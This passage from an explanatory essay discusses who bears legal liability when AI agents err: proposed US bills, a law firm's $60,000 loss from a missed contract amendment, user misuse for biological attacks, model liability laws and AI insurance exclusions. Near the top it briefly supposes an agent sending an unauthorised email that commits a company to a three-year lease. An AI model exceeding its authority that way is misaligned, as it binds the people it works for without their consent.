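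This rule fits an agent that breaks into another company's computers much better than one that misreads a contract. The furniture company is a third party to the developer, but a court might not regard an overlooked amendment as an action against anyone. The claim would be more promising if the agent had sent the warehouse owner an unauthorised email committing the company to three more years.

The proposed AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems and let individuals sue for defective design or failure to warn, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Stone in *Proposed Senate Bill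 Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

The RISE Act would instead shield developers from certain lawsuits when professionals use their AI, provided the developers publish details of their training data, tests, instructions and known failures. Lawyers and doctors would remain liable to their clients (VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*). Under the bill, the law firm would get better information about the agent's weaknesses but would have even less chance of recovering its $60,000. Congress has passed none of these proposals.

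### When the user commits a crime

A biological attack would be different because the user would have intended the harm. The attacker would be liable but almost certainly unable to pay, so victims would seek compensation from the developer. Courts often treat a deliberate crime as breaking the causal link between an earlier careless act and the harm, unless the defendant should have foreseen the crime and had a duty to guard against it.

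No court seems to have decided who is liable when an AI agent's advice on biology causes harm. The closest parallel is a set of lawsuits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which allege that ChatGPT helped or encouraged the gunman. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*), and that chatbots aren't liable when someone puts factual information to criminal use (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

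A developer might find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen misuse in biology, especially if it has publicly warned of the danger, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Anthropic's classifiers would help its defence because they are evidence that it took precautions. A developer that had not tested for misuse or blocked any of it could more easily claim ignorance, but would look more careless.

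Victims would also have to prove that the AI made a difference. If the attacker could have found the same information in a library, or had the skill to succeed without help, the developer could argue that the attack would have happened anyway. The evidence on how much AI helps attackers is too uncertain to settle this for people in general, let alone for one attacker. Conversation records might show what the model contributed, but there may be none if the attacker ran an open-weight model on their own computer.

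The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group concerned with extreme risks from AI, has written a model state law to remove some of these obstacles. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. A developer that released a model's weights would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, even if someone else had modified the model. Deployers and ordinary users would be exempt.

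*The Wrong Fix*, Alliance for the Future's criticism of a New York AI bill, makes the usual objection that holding developers liable for misuse of their models is like blaming Ford whenever a criminal misuses a car. The comparison is fair for a model that repeats textbook biology. It is less convincing when a developer knows its model can supply rare expertise, because the model can then teach a criminal the skills needed to cause harm, while a car maker supplies only the car. In either case, liability is a poor main safeguard. The damage from a pandemic could exceed any company's assets, so victims might recover very little, and a company that a smaller disaster would already bankrupt has no added financial reason to prevent a larger one.

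### Whether developers or deployers should pay

The argument for holding developers liable is that they can fix a fault for everyone at once. If a model regularly misses amendments, its developer can correct this in one update, while 10,000 law firms would each have to find and work around the problem. The Future of Life Institute makes a similar argument for another model law, which would treat advanced AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. The Institute for Law & AI adds that nobody yet knows which precautions are enough, so developers will look for better ones only if they bear the cost of failure.

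Under the product liability model law, a developer would stop being the manufacturer only if someone altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. An ordinary plugin would hardly count, because it leaves the model unchanged and developers encourage people to install plugins. The law would also let a claimant hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, and it would void contracts that shift a developer's liability to other businesses. This would ease some of the burden on the law firm, which now pays its client in full and recovers almost nothing.

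The argument for making deployers pay is that they understand the work. The law firm knew that a wrong date could cost its client $60,000, and it could have checked the date in a few minutes. It also chose the plugin, set the permissions and charged for the work. If the developer covered every such loss, firms would have less reason to check, and the developer would have to raise its prices for everyone or stop selling tools for legal work.

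For ordinary mistakes in professional work, the deployer should usually pay the client, because it is the only party that can check the particular case. It should be able to recover the money from the developer if the error came from a fault that reasonable checking would not have found, or that the developer knew about and did not disclose. The case for developer liability is stronger when a tenant or saver uses an agent without a professional. Current law protects these people least, because they can sue only a company whose terms they accepted.

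### What insurance covers

A law firm would normally turn to its professional liability insurer, which covers careless work. Many of these policies were written before firms used agents and don't mention AI. An insurer may treat an amendment the agent missed as an ordinary error, but it could dispute the claim if the firm had said in its application that lawyers review everything.

Some insurers have started to exclude AI explicitly. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage and often already exclude professional work, so the change matters less to a law firm than to a laboratory whose agent controls equipment. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and directors'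 policies, which removes cover for claims arising from almost any use, development or deployment of AI. If the law firm's policy included this exclusion, the firm might have to pay the $60,000 itself.

The regulator for English solicitors requires them to carry insurance on minimum terms that list the permitted exclusions, so an insurer can't add one for AI. Most American states, by contrast, don't require lawyers to have malpractice insurance. A client there could win a case against a small firm and still not be paid if the firm's policy excludes AI.

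Specialist insurers have begun to sell cover for AI failures. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London market that pays for certain losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. To price such a policy, an insurer needs to know how often the tool normally fails, and for legal work published tests give only a rough estimate. A model update can also change the failure rate suddenly, so a firm that buys this cover should check whether the policy still applies after the developer replaces the model.
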